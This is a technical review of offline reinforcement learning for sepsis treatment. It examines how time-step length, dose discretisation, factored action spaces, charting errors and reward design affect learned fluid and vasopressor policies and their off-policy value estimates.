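An average discards values that the doctor saw, even when the order of events is intact. Schulam and Saria tested how this affects estimates in a simulation where they knew the true effect of treatment. They generated data from a randomly disturbed spring, hid four of every five observations to imitate a patchy record, and made treatment more likely when recent visible values were low. They then averaged the observations over windows of 10, 20 or 25 time steps and estimated the treatment's effect from each version.

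When treatment did not depend on past values, every version estimated the effect correctly. As that dependence grew, the wide-window estimates became less accurate, and with windows of 20 and 25 steps, one of the two numbers describing the effect had the wrong sign. A model that used the exact measurement times had no such bias. The test conditions favored the averaged data, because Schulam and Saria gave every model the correct value of everything except the treatment effect and recorded each treatment separately instead of summing them. The bias comes from ordinary confounding, since a patient whose pressure held steady at 66 and one whose pressure dropped to 54 and rebounded have the same average, but the doctor treated only one of them.

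The true effect is unknown in real sepsis data, so Lu and colleagues could only compare recommendations. Moving from one-hour to four-hour windows led to more aggressive recommended treatment with both their standard recurrent encoder and the similar GRU encoder, but which treatment increased depended on the encoder. With the standard encoder, the policy recommended vasopressors 40% more often and fluid alone 34% less often. With the GRU encoder, overall recommended fluid use rose by 20%, and recommendations of the maximum fluid dose more than doubled.

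### One, two, four and eight hours compared

Sun and Tang ran the first controlled comparison of step lengths for sepsis. They prepared MIMIC-III in steps of one, two, four and eight hours and kept only the 18,377 intensive-care stays that appeared in all four versions, of which 5.9% ended in death. For each version they trained an encoder, estimated the clinicians' behaviour policy and learned policies with batch-constrained Q-learning. They scaled the fluid categories to the step length so that each category meant the same hourly rate in every version. The discounting still differed, because they used a discount factor of 0.99 per step for learning at all four lengths. Over 48 hours, that shrinks a reward of 100 to 89 with four-hour steps but to 62 with one-hour steps.

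A policy that acts every hour and one that acts every eight hours cannot be scored directly on the same data, so Sun and Tang translated actions between step lengths. When the policy's step is longer than the data's, they repeat its dose. For example, if a four-hour policy chooses fluid category 2, each of the four one-hour rows gets category 2. When the policy's step is shorter, the data have no state for the hours in between, so they repeat the policy's first choice. A one-hour policy that chooses 125 to 250 mL of fluid per hour is treated as choosing 500 to 1,000 mL over four hours. For vasopressors, they take the highest level rather than the total.

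The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting at evaluation, so a policy's value is the percentage of patients who would survive. The clinicians' value was 94.09. The table covers the policies trained with a fixed nearest-neighbour estimate of clinicians' behaviour. It gives their values on test patients, estimated by a form of weighted importance sampling, with effective sample sizes in brackets.

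| Step of the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (48) | 96.26 (47) | 97.58 (26) | 93.33 (50) |
| 2 hours | 93.48 (74) | 95.16 (81) | 91.35 (45) | 91.80 (81) |
| 4 hours | 94.87 (163) | 94.87 (163) | 94.92 (162) | 94.37 (144) |
| 8 hours | 94.12 (341) | 94.13 (327) | 92.66 (311) | 94.06 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall, but their results support this only weakly. Of the 16 confidence intervals, 15 contain the clinicians' score of 94.09. The exception is the two-hour policy on one-hour data, whose interval starts at 94.12. Its effective sample size is 47, out of roughly 2,750 test patients. At a mortality of 5.9%, two or three deaths would be expected among 47 patients, and the difference between the policy's score of 96.26 and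 the clinicians' 94.09 is equivalent to about one death.

In the third row, the one-hour and two-hour policies get identical scores on four-hour data because the translation lets each choose only once per window. This restriction removes the one advantage a shorter step is supposed to have, the ability to react at 09:00 instead of waiting until noon.

Sun and Tang also scored the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which gave all four the same score, 95.30, on four-hour data. Several of the printed intervals for these estimates do not contain the estimate itself. For the one-hour policy on one-hour data, the estimate is 94.38 and the interval runs from 94.69 to 94.90. These results can't answer the question either.

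A second set of policies, trained with a neural network's estimate of clinicians' behaviour, was less stable. Its eight-hour policy scored 96.88 on two-hour data with an effective sample size of 2.19. Since 94% of patients survive, two patients picked at random would both survive 88% of the time, so an estimate based on so few will usually look excellent. Sun and Tang found that candidate policies with small effective sample sizes had values near 100, while those with larger ones had lower values. They therefore required a minimum effective sample size when choosing policies, but had to set the cutoffs by hand, from 40 for one-hour data to 275 for eight-hour data.

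By the usual measure, the policies also looked unlike the doctors. Almost all of them most often recommended no vasopressor and little fluid.

### Why shorter steps make the weights less stable

An importance weight is a product with one factor for each time step. Each factor is the probability that the evaluation policy would give the recorded dose, divided by the probability that the clinicians would. A 48-hour stay has 6 factors with eight-hour steps, 12 with four-hour steps and 48 with one-hour steps.

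Suppose each factor is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal chance. The factors average 1, so the policy neither favours nor avoids the recorded care overall, but their products vary more as steps are added. The average of the squared factor is (1.44 + 0.64) / 2 = 1.04, so over H steps the effective sample size shrinks to about 1 / 1.04^H of the number of patients. For the same 48-hour records of 1,000 patients, the effective sample size is about 790 with eight-hour steps, 620 with four-hour steps and 150 with one-hour steps.

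Real factors vary far more than that. Sun and Tang soften each learned policy so that it follows its own preferred dose 90% of the time and the clinicians' pattern otherwise. If the recorded dose is the preferred one and clinicians give it 40% of the time, the factor is 0.94 / 0.4, or 2.35. If the recorded dose is any other, the factor is 0.1. Two disagreements in a stay therefore multiply a patient's weight by 0.01, and a stay with 48 decisions has many more chances for disagreement than one with 12. Neighbouring one-hour decisions are often alike, so a policy may also agree with the clinicians for long stretches, which gives a few patients enormous weights.

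Sun and Tang cap the weights at 1.438^H, where H is the number of steps, to keep the step lengths comparable. The cap is about 78 for 12 steps and about 37 million for 48, so it does little to stop a few patients from dominating the one-hour estimate. In their validation data, effective sample sizes exceeded 350 with eight-hour steps but reached only about 80 with one-hour steps.

Shorter time steps describe care more faithfully but make its value harder to estimate. A high effective sample size with eight-hour steps means only that the estimate is stable, and the estimate can still be based on patient states that never occurred.

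### The resampling trial

To measure how much harm resampling does, researchers have to run the learned policies and compare the results with the estimates. Frost and colleagues did this in 2026 in two simulated environments, neither of which involves sepsis. One is a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The other is a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies.

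The diabetes simulator has 30 virtual patients and moves in 10-minute steps. Frost and colleagues altered it so that each insulin decision stayed in force for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. They trained a controller to act as a competent but imperfect clinician, recorded 10 million transitions of its care, and made four versions of the record. One kept the true decision times, one treated every 10-minute step as a separate decision, and two averaged the data, one into two-hour windows and one into four-hour windows. The windowed versions already used the corrected indexing, which pairs each state with the action from the next window.

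They then trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data. Two of the algorithms were relatives of Q-learning that discourage actions rare in the data, and the third, behavioural cloning, copies the recorded decisions. Both Q-learning methods outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the true decision times. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the clinician whose records it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than when trained on the unprocessed data. Two-hour windows reduced performance less, and 10-minute steps reduced it less still. Results on the grid task were very similar.

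Behavioural cloning matters here because estimating a behaviour policy is the same task. Under policies cloned from the windowed records, nearly every episode ended early with glucose at a life-threatening extreme, even though the clinician they copied was competent.

Frost and colleagues also used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's value from the records, then compared the estimate with the true result. The estimates were reasonably accurate for the unprocessed and 10-minute data, but for the windowed data they were 1.5 to 3 times what the policies achieved. An estimator trained on distorted records reproduces the distortion, and the policy has chosen the actions whose value the distortion inflates.

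The 60% figure should not be carried over to sepsis. The simulated controller uses little beyond glucose, the current insulin rate, the time and recent meals, so few other inputs can compensate when averaging blurs one of them. Its decisions come at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. No decision lasted more than two hours, so a four-hour window always blended several, which may or may not be true of fluids and vasopressors on a given ward. The simulation also showed that an estimate computed on resampled data can miss the damage resampling has done. That result does carry over to sepsis, and every sepsis estimate in Sun and Tang's table is computed on resampled data.

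### Letting the steps vary

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals between decisions. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) made a similar case in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, objecting to the artificial reshaping of data that fixed intervals require. In a semi-Markov decision process each action lasts for its own length of time, Δt, and the Bellman target becomes

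r + γ^Δt × (value of the next state),

where r is the discounted reward collected while the action was in force. With a discount of 0.99 per 10 minutes, a dose held for an hour discounts the future by 0.99⁶, or 0.94, and a dose held for 10 minutes by 0.99. A learner can then use decisions at 10:00, 10:20 and 13:00 as they happened.

This is harder with hospital records than with Frost and colleagues' simulated data, which marked every decision. A real chart shows when a doctor changed the norepinephrine rate, but usually not when the doctor looked at the monitor and left the rate alone. If researchers count only the changes as decisions, they miss the decisions to wait, which may be the most common ones in intensive care.

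Shortening the windows is the easier remedy, but it has limits even apart from its effect on the weights. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) tests 3-, 6-, 9- and 12-hour windows in a model that predicts patients' future course. Six-hour windows did best on every task, probably because three-hour windows each held too few events and the longer ones smoothed away rapid changes. That model does not recommend sepsis doses, and the best window length for it need not be the best for other models. One-hour windows lose little for vital signs that nurses chart hourly, but for lactate, most would hold only a value carried forward from earlier in the day.

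## How are fluid and vasopressor doses turned into actions?

After choosing a time step, researchers have to reduce the fluid and vasopressor doses given in each window to one action from a short list. This is because Q-learning compares a fixed set of actions, and calculating importance weights requires a probability for each one.

Researchers usually define 25 actions. For each time window, they add up the intravenous fluid given and take the highest vasopressor rate, then sort each number into one of five categories ("none" and four dose ranges). Each pair of categories is one action. Raghu and colleagues limited their 2017 actions to these two treatments because both matter a great deal in sepsis and doctors disagree about when to give them and how much.

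### One patient in the grid

Sun and Tang use the following dose cutoffs for a four-hour window. Vasopressor rates are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The numbers in the cells are only labels.

| Fluid in 4 hours | No vasopressor | Below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.45 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 500 mL | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
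| 500 to 1,000 mL | 10 | 11 | **12** | 13 | 14 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 mL | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 2,000 mL or more | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

Suppose a man receives 700 mL of fluid between noon and 16:00, and his vasopressor rate peaks at 0.10. This combination is coded as action 12, and in the standard setup the learning program gets only that label. The label doesn't show that action 13 is a slightly larger dose or that action 0 is no treatment, so the program has to estimate the value of each action separately.

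The 0.10 may not be norepinephrine, because researchers convert other vasopressors to an equivalent norepinephrine dose. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024), for example, divides phenylephrine doses by 10 and dopamine doses by 100, and multiplies vasopressin doses by 2.5. A rate of 0.10 could then mean 1 microgram of phenylephrine, 10 micrograms of dopamine, or 0.04 units of vasopressin per minute. The 2026 guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, but a policy that works with one converted rate can only recommend a higher total, not a second drug.

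### Quartiles or clinical thresholds

The AI Clinician and Raghu et al. split each drug's nonzero recorded doses at the quartiles, so each resulting category holds about a quarter of the windows in which that drug was given. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) follows the same procedure on MIMIC data and reports the cut points. The table lists these alongside Sun and Tang's, with the hourly fluid rates multiplied by four to give four-hour totals.

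| Dose category | Fluid, clinical cuts | Fluid, quartile cuts | Vasopressor, clinical cuts | Vasopressor, quartile cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 500 mL | under 80 mL | below 0.08 | below 0.061 |
| 2 | 500 to 1,000 mL | 80 to 300 mL | 0.08 to 0.20 | 0.061 to 0.15 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 2,000 mL | 300 to 856 mL | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.313 |
| 4 | 2,000 mL or more | over 856 mL | 0.45 or more | over 0.313 |

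The man's 700 mL moves from category 2 to category 3 under the quartile cuts. These cuts are low because fluid doses have a long-tailed distribution, in which most four-hour windows contain very little fluid and a few contain a great deal. In the synthetic records from *The Health Gym* (Kuo, Polizzotto and colleagues, 2022), which mirror a MIMIC-III sepsis cohort, a quarter of the windows have less than 14 mL of fluid, half have less than 59 mL, and three quarters have less than 229 mL.

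As a result, the lower quartile categories are nearly identical as treatments. Few doctors would regard choosing between 70 mL and 100 mL over four hours as a decision, yet the program estimates a separate value for each. Any difference between the estimates is probably due to noise or differences between the patients, but Q-learning still picks the higher value. The narrow categories also affect the importance weights. Applying Sun and Tang's softening to quartile categories would cut a patient's weight to a tenth if the doctor gave 70 mL when the policy preferred 100 mL, the same as if the doctor had given four litres.

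*Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020) replaced the AI Clinician's fluid quartiles with cuts at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 mL on the advice of a critical care physician. These cuts are closer to how doctors order fluid. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) reports that the most common boluses (volumes given quickly) are 500 and 1,000 mL and that very few exceed 2,000 mL.

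The clinical cuts also have drawbacks. If the real records resemble the synthetic ones, at least three quarters of windows fall into "none" or "under 500 mL", leaving few examples of larger doses. The lowest dose category covers a 20 mL drip as well as a 490 mL infusion. The cuts also fall exactly on the most common doses. A 500 mL bolus belongs to category 2, but if a window boundary falls halfway through it, it is recorded as 250 mL in each of two windows, both in category 1.

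Splitting doses into quartiles balances the categories of each drug but not the combinations of the two. In the counts from *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, 16,659 of 46,708 windows (36%) had neither fluids nor vasopressors, and 86% had no vasopressor. The 20 combinations that include a vasopressor share the remaining 6,364 windows. Two of them have only 145 windows each, which the program then divides among all the patient states.

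Some studies, such as *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026), still use quartile cuts. Others have changed the size of the grid. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) has 30 actions. *POPCORN* (2020) has 20, with hourly windows and a smallest fluid category that starts at 200 mL, and about 85% of its time points had no treatment. The definition of "no treatment" therefore differs between studies, which changes what it means for a policy to treat more or less than doctors do.

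### What a category leaves out

Action 12 covers many different courses of treatment. The man might have received 500 mL in the first ten minutes and then a slow drip, or a steady 175 mL an hour. His vasopressor might have run at 0.10 for the full four hours, a total of 24 micrograms per kilogram, or for only ten minutes, a total of 1. It might have been rising at 16:00 because he was getting worse, or falling because he was recovering. *POPCORN* adds up the vasopressor dose in each hourly window instead of taking the maximum, but 15 minutes at 0.40 gives the same total as a full hour at 0.10.

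The grid also omits the type of fluid. Raghu and colleagues adjust the volume for tonicity (how concentrated the fluid is compared with blood), so a strong salt solution counts as a larger volume than was given. But the action still specifies only a volume, so a policy cannot choose between fluids.

The top categories have no upper limit, so a patient who gets 2.1 litres and one who gets 6 litres are in the same fluid category. For vasopressors, *POPCORN* has doses of up to 150 micrograms per kilogram per hour (2.5 per minute), more than five times the rate at which Sun and Tang's top category starts. When Sun and Tang converted fluid doses between step lengths, they had to set an upper limit and used the 95th percentile of the training data.

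When doses are grouped into categories, the estimated value of choosing "2,000 mL or more" is an average over whatever doctors gave within that category to patients in that state. The estimate therefore applies to a policy that picks the category and leaves the exact dose, timing and fluid to doctors who behave like those in the records. If a nurse read the recommendation as 4 litres when the doctors had mostly given 2.2 litres, the estimate would not apply.

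### Treatments outside the grid

Gottesman and colleagues showed that giving a program too few actions to choose from can distort its policy. They trained a program to decide only when to intubate, or put a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. They explain that the program learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but intubation was the only care it could choose. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

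A program can also attribute the effect of one treatment to another that doctors give alongside it. Suppose 100 patients in the same model state are getting worse. Doctors intubate 50 of them and give them vasopressors, and 35 live. The other 50 get neither treatment, and 25 live. If the vasopressors caused the whole difference, intubation had no effect, but a program whose only action is intubation will still find 70% survival with it and 50% without.

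The 25-action grid omits antibiotics, steroids and ventilation. A doctor who recognises sepsis early will probably start antibiotics and fluids at about the same time, so a program that has no record of the antibiotics may attribute their benefit to the fluids. Including other treatments in the state can reduce this problem. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* does this for mechanical ventilation, so the program can compare ventilated patients with one another. The estimated value then assumes that doctors keep handling everything outside the grid as they did in the records.

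### Adding the effects of the two drugs

Putting the missing treatments into the grid quickly makes it too large. Adding a yes-or-no choice for each of antibiotics, steroids and ventilation would turn 25 actions into 200, most of them with almost no patients. Tang, Makar and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, avoid this by estimating the effect of each treatment separately and adding the results:

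Q(s, fluid, vasopressor) = q₁(s, fluid) + q₂(s, vasopressor).

Every window with 1 to 2 litres of fluid now helps to estimate the value of that much fluid, whatever the vasopressor dose. In a table of states, there are 9 numbers to estimate per state instead of 25, and with the three extra treatments there would be 12 instead of 200.

Valuing a pair of doses as the sum of a fluid value and a vasopressor value assumes that the effect of one drug does not depend on the dose of the other. Tang and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if three conditions hold: the patient's condition splits into parts that each respond to only one treatment, the rewards add up across these parts, and the policy sets each dose from its own part. The sum can also be exact when these conditions fail, but nobody can confirm that without knowing the true model of how patients respond.

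Adding the drugs' estimated effects can lead to the right treatment even when the sum is inexact, depending on how the drugs interact. In this invented example, equal numbers of patients get each of the four treatments, and the estimates are the best additive fit to the true survival rates.

| Treatment | True survival, drugs reinforce each other | Additive estimate | True survival, drugs interfere | Additive estimate |
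|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 48% | 50% | 54% |
| Fluid only | 60% | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Vasopressor only | 60% | 62% | 60% | 56% |
| Both | 78% | 76% | 54% | 58% |

The additive estimate ranks "both" first each time. This is correct when the drugs reinforce each other, but when they interfere with each other, choosing both lowers survival by 6 points. Tang and colleagues say their approach is unsuitable when the interaction opposes the drugs' separate effects, and that researchers should then add an interaction term or return to the full list.

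They expect sepsis to suit an additive model because fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure in different ways, and there is some evidence that the combination corrects low blood pressure better. That may be too optimistic, because the two treatments are also partial substitutes, which is why the trial of early vasopressors could give patients about a litre less fluid. Once a vasopressor has restored the pressure, more fluid may mainly add swelling, but an additive model would still tend to recommend both.

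Tang and colleagues tested the factored method on simulated sepsis patients with three yes-or-no treatments. Two of the treatments affect blood pressure, so the assumption that treatment effects add together was partly wrong. When the simulated doctors chose treatments at random, the factored method beat the ordinary one with fewer than 5,000 patient episodes. With more data the ordinary method eventually overtook it, because extra patients do not reduce the error from ignoring how treatments interact.

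On 19,287 MIMIC-III patients, the factored policy had an estimated value of 91.62 (standard error 2.12), against 90.29 for the clinicians, on a scale where 100 would mean that everyone survived 48 hours. The gap is smaller than one standard error, so it is not evidence of better survival. The recommended doses differed more clearly. The ordinary method almost never recommended more than 500 mL of fluid, while the factored policy did so more often, as the clinicians did. Tang and colleagues suggest that doctors gave large volumes to very varied patients, which left the ordinary method with few comparable examples of each dose combination. The factored policy looks more sensible to a doctor, but its similarity to current practice does not show that it would save more patients.

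*Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces* extends the idea by using causal inference to work out when such a split is unbiased. It reports that its method learns from less data than earlier methods on an offline sepsis task. The analysis assumes no unobserved confounders, which is hard to defend for intensive-care records.

### Doses as continuous numbers

A policy can also recommend exact doses, such as 620 mL of fluid and a vasopressor dose of 0.11. Huang, Cao and Rahmani (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Sepsis Treatment*, argue for this because coarse categories cause problems in both learning and evaluation. Continuous doses need no category boundaries or open-ended top category, and they let the program use the fact that 600 mL lies between 500 and 700 mL.

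*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives separate doses for fluid, the steroid hydrocortisone, and three kinds of vasopressor. It concludes that patients need more fluid in the first 12 hours and may need less dobutamine and norepinephrine. The conclusion about vasopressors deserves caution because any severity of illness that the state doesn't capture would make lower doses look better.

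Continuous doses make evaluation harder because a policy's exact dose rarely matches the doctor's. If the policy always gives 620 mL and the doctor gave 600, the importance weight is zero, and almost no patient would count. The evaluator has to spread each recommendation over a range of doses, and the width of that range is as much a judgement call as the boundaries between dose bins. A continuous policy can also choose doses between or beyond those in the records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) adds a search that deliberately explores states the records do not contain, where the result cannot be checked directly against logged outcomes.

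### When the chart is wrong

All these methods assume that the patient received what the chart shows. A nurse may record a bolus late, which can move it into the next window, or a doctor may order a drug that nobody gives. *Learning from the Unseen* (Bian, Zhou and Cui, 2026) treats the true action as hidden and the charted one as a noisy record of it, and also uses the patient's next state and the reward to infer the true action.

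Suppose half of the patients in some state get fluid. The chart wrongly shows no fluid for 10% of the patients who got it, and correctly shows none for 90% of those who did not. Blood pressure then rises in 60% of patients who got fluid and 20% of those who did not. If a patient's chart shows no fluid but their pressure rose, the weight for having received fluid is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the weight for not having received it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.09. The probability that this patient got fluid is therefore 25%, so the method counts the window as one quarter fluid and three quarters no fluid. The error rates are unknown in practice, so the method alternates between estimating them and updating these probabilities until both stop changing. The resulting value estimator, called LURE, combines importance weights with a fitted value model.

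Bian and colleagues tested LURE in three non-medical simulations in which 5% to 30% of actions were recorded wrongly. Five standard estimators that treated the recorded actions as correct were biased in all three. LURE's estimates were centred on the true value, and its 95% confidence intervals contained that value in 91% to 98% of runs.

The method was applied to 500 MIMIC-III stays with complete data for 20 decision points, with the action reduced to fluid or no fluid. The value is a discounted sum of SOFA scores, so lower is better. The comparison estimator is doubly robust and uses the chart data as recorded.

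| Policy | Standard estimate (95% interval) | LURE estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give fluid | 66.29 (63.78 to 68.79) | 62.10 (60.16 to 64.04) |
| Give fluid if SOFA is 3 or more | 66.91 (64.27 to 69.55) | 65.92 (64.30 to 67.53) |
| Never give fluid | 67.15 (62.42 to 71.88) | 68.63 (67.03 to 70.22) |

The standard method cannot distinguish between the three policies, while LURE clearly favours always giving fluid. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discount weights sum to 10, so the LURE values correspond to average SOFA scores of about 6.2 with fluid and 6.9 without. A yes-or-no action does not specify how much fluid to give. Requiring 20 complete decision points also excludes patients who died or recovered early.

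LURE's assumptions are a bigger concern. It requires the charted action, the reward and the next state to be independent of one another given the current state and the true action. But the SOFA score is calculated from measurements such as platelets, creatinine and blood pressure, which are normally part of the patient's state too, so a SOFA-based reward will tend to move with the next state whatever the treatment was. Charting probably also gets worse when a patient suddenly deteriorates, which would link the charting error to the next state. LURE could then wrongly infer from a patient's natural recovery that uncharted fluid was given, which would make fluid look better than it is.

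## What is the policy rewarded for?

Q-learning picks the doses with the highest expected return, so the reward determines which doses count as good. Nearly all sepsis studies reward survival at the end of the stay. Many also add smaller rewards in each time window for signs of recovery, which change both the policy and what its estimated value measures.

### A single reward at the end

The simplest reward is zero in every time window except the last, where it is positive if the patient lived and equally negative if the patient died. Raghu and colleagues used ±15 in their 2017 work on continuous states, and Komorowski and colleagues used ±100 for the AI Clinician. The size doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales all returns equally.

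Sun and Tang used a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, which can change what a program learns. If 60 of every 100 very sick patients die despite aggressive treatment, rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death give that treatment an average of −20, which is lower than the starting estimate of 0 for an untried dose. With Sun and Tang's rewards, the average is 40, which is higher than the starting estimate, though a neural network could still extrapolate a higher value for the untried dose.

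The two designs also treat the timing of a death differently. With rewards of plus and minus 100 and a discount of 0.95 per window, a death contributes −86 to the return after 3 windows and −51 after 13, so a policy gets credit for postponing a death by 40 hours. When death earns 0, its timing has no effect on the return.

### Which deaths count

The AI Clinician's reward depends on survival to 90 days. Raghu and colleagues based theirs on in-hospital death instead, because factors missing from the records can affect who dies over three months. But their reward counts a patient who goes home and dies a week later as a success. Both outcomes also include deaths after a switch to comfort care, which the doses were no longer meant to prevent.

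*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) uses a shorter limit, death within 48 hours of the last observation, and reports mortality just above 9% in 19,611 MIMIC-III patients. Gottesman and colleagues' cohort was almost the same size and had 21% mortality within 90 days. If the two cohorts are alike, more than half of the patients who died within 90 days count as survivors under the shorter limit.

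Even a single paper can be unclear about which deaths the reward counts. In their 2017 paper on deep reinforcement learning, Raghu and colleagues name in-hospital death as the outcome but describe the final reward as depending on whether the patient survived the intensive-care stay. A patient who died on an ordinary ward after leaving intensive care would count as a death under the first description and a survivor under the second.

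### Rewards along the way

A stay in Gottesman and colleagues' data can include up to 20 decisions but has only one outcome, so it is hard to tell which decision helped. *medR* (2026) adds that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good care, and warns of "superstitious learning" from such outcomes. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a reward based only on survival is simple and hard to specify wrongly, but the program needs more patients to learn from it and off-policy estimates become noisier.

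Raghu and colleagues therefore added a reward after every window, based on the SOFA score and lactate:

r = −0.025 × [1 if SOFA is unchanged and above zero, otherwise 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate).

The first term is a small penalty for failing to improve. It is the same at a SOFA score of 1 as at 20, although Raghu and colleagues say that a reward should penalise high scores. The second term subtracts 0.125 for each point the SOFA score rises and adds 0.125 for each point it falls. The third term also penalises a rise in lactate and rewards a fall, but it uses tanh, which levels off at 1, so it never adds or subtracts more than 2. At the end, the policy receives +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies.

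Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises from 8 to 10 and her lactate from 2 to 3 mmol/L. The first term is zero because SOFA changed. The second is −0.125 × 2 = −0.25, and the third is −2 × tanh(1) = −1.52. Her reward for the window is about −1.77, and lactate accounts for 86% of it.

A one-unit rise in lactate lowers the reward as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, equivalent to three organ systems going from normal to the worst grade. Even a lactate rise of 0.1, which may be measurement noise, lowers the reward by 0.20, more than a one-point rise in SOFA does. Raghu and colleagues chose the weights after trying several and give no clinical reason for this ratio.

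Later researchers reused the formula anyway. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) combines it with 90-day mortality, but the formula as printed also applies the lactate weight to SOFA, so a two-point rise in SOFA would lower the reward by 4 instead of 0.25. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the same three terms to train a language model and subtracts 10 for breaking a sepsis guideline, a third of the difference between the rewards for survival and death.

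*Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses different weights. It subtracts one point for each point of SOFA gained, plus a tenth of the current score in every window, and sets the final reward at plus or minus 25. The patient above would get −4.32 instead of −1.77, and a one-unit rise in lactate would count as much as a 1.5-point rise in SOFA, instead of a 12-point rise.

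SOFA also has a problem as a reward because its circulation grade depends partly on the vasopressor dose. A patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 and no vasopressor scores 1 for circulation. On norepinephrine, she scores 3 for up to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and 4 above that, even if the drug is working. Starting a low dose lowers the reward by 0.25 under Raghu and colleagues' weights. The policy regains this when the drug stops, so the penalty mostly cancels over a full stay. A penalty on the current score does not cancel, because it applies in every window on the drug. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark for treatment policies, uses a reward based on SOFA and also penalises vasopressor use explicitly.

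### Does survival still dominate?

Raghu and colleagues say they chose the form and weights so that the intermediate rewards would not "eclipse" the final one. This is true for a single window, since the SOFA term cannot exceed 3 even if the score crosses its whole range, and the lactate term cannot exceed 2.

Without discounting, the rewards for SOFA changes over a whole stay depend only on the first and last scores, so they still total at most 3. The lactate rewards have no such limit, because tanh gives a larger total for several small changes than for one large one. If lactate falls from 9 to 1 in a single window, the reward is 2.0. If it falls by half a unit in each of 16 windows, the total is 14.8, almost as much as the reward for surviving. A fall this slow would fit within the records, which cover up to 72 hours, or 18 windows, around the onset of sepsis.

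The same flaw can give the policy a positive net reward when a patient's lactate rises and then returns to its starting level. A rise of 4 units in one window gives a reward of −2.0, and a fall of one unit in each of the next four windows gives a total of 6.1, for a net reward of 4.1.

Such cases are probably rare. Using the same reward in their 2018 model-based work, Raghu and colleagues report an average logged return of 9.90 for the clinicians. With 13% mortality, the final rewards alone would average about 11.1 before discounting, or 9.8 with a discount factor of 0.99 over 13 windows. The intermediate rewards therefore seem to add or subtract little on average.

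A learned policy chooses between doses by comparing their expected returns, and neighbouring doses probably differ little in their effect on survival. Surviving is worth 30 points more than dying, so a dose that reduces the risk of death by one percentage point gains 0.30. A dose that leaves lactate 0.15 mmol/L lower for the rest of the stay gains the same amount. Small differences in lactate can therefore determine the recommended dose, even though the final outcome makes up most of the return, as Raghu and colleagues intended.

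Defining the reward as the change in a single score for the patient's condition, with no cap, prevents a policy from accumulating reward by repeatedly worsening and improving that condition. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the last score minus the first, whatever happened in between. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes close to this. It trains a network to predict the risk of death from current measurements and uses the fall in the log-odds of death as the reward. If the predicted risk rises from 20% to 30%, the reward is −0.54. The predictor's mistakes carry over to the policy. For instance, if patients on vasopressors mostly died because they were sicker, the network may predict a higher risk of death from measurements that reflect the treatment.

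### Reading a return as a death rate

A return means little to a doctor, so researchers often translate it into mortality. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximation for a final reward of plus or minus 100:

value ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m),

where γ is the discount factor, T the average number of windows in a stay and m the death rate. With γ = 0.95 and T = 13, γ^T is 0.513. The cohort's 21% mortality gives 0.513 × 58, or about 30, which agrees with the estimated value of the physicians' policy. Solving for m gives the death rate that other values imply.

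| Value | Implied death rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 21% |
| 40 | 11% |
| 50 | 1% |
| 51 | 0% |
| 70 | impossible with stays of 13 windows |

Gottesman and colleagues point out that a value of 50 already means practically no deaths. One of their model-based estimates for the learned policy was 70, which by the formula would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall to about seven windows.

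A change in length of stay can look like a change in survival. If mortality stayed at 21% but stays shortened from 13 windows to 10, the value would rise from 30 to 35, which the formula with T = 13 converts to 16% mortality. Evaluation makes this worse because short stays are more likely to match a policy at every step. In Gottesman and colleagues' test data, patients whose treatment matched the learned policy throughout stayed 3.7 windows on average. With 21% mortality, stays that short have a value of 48, which the same formula converts to 3% mortality.

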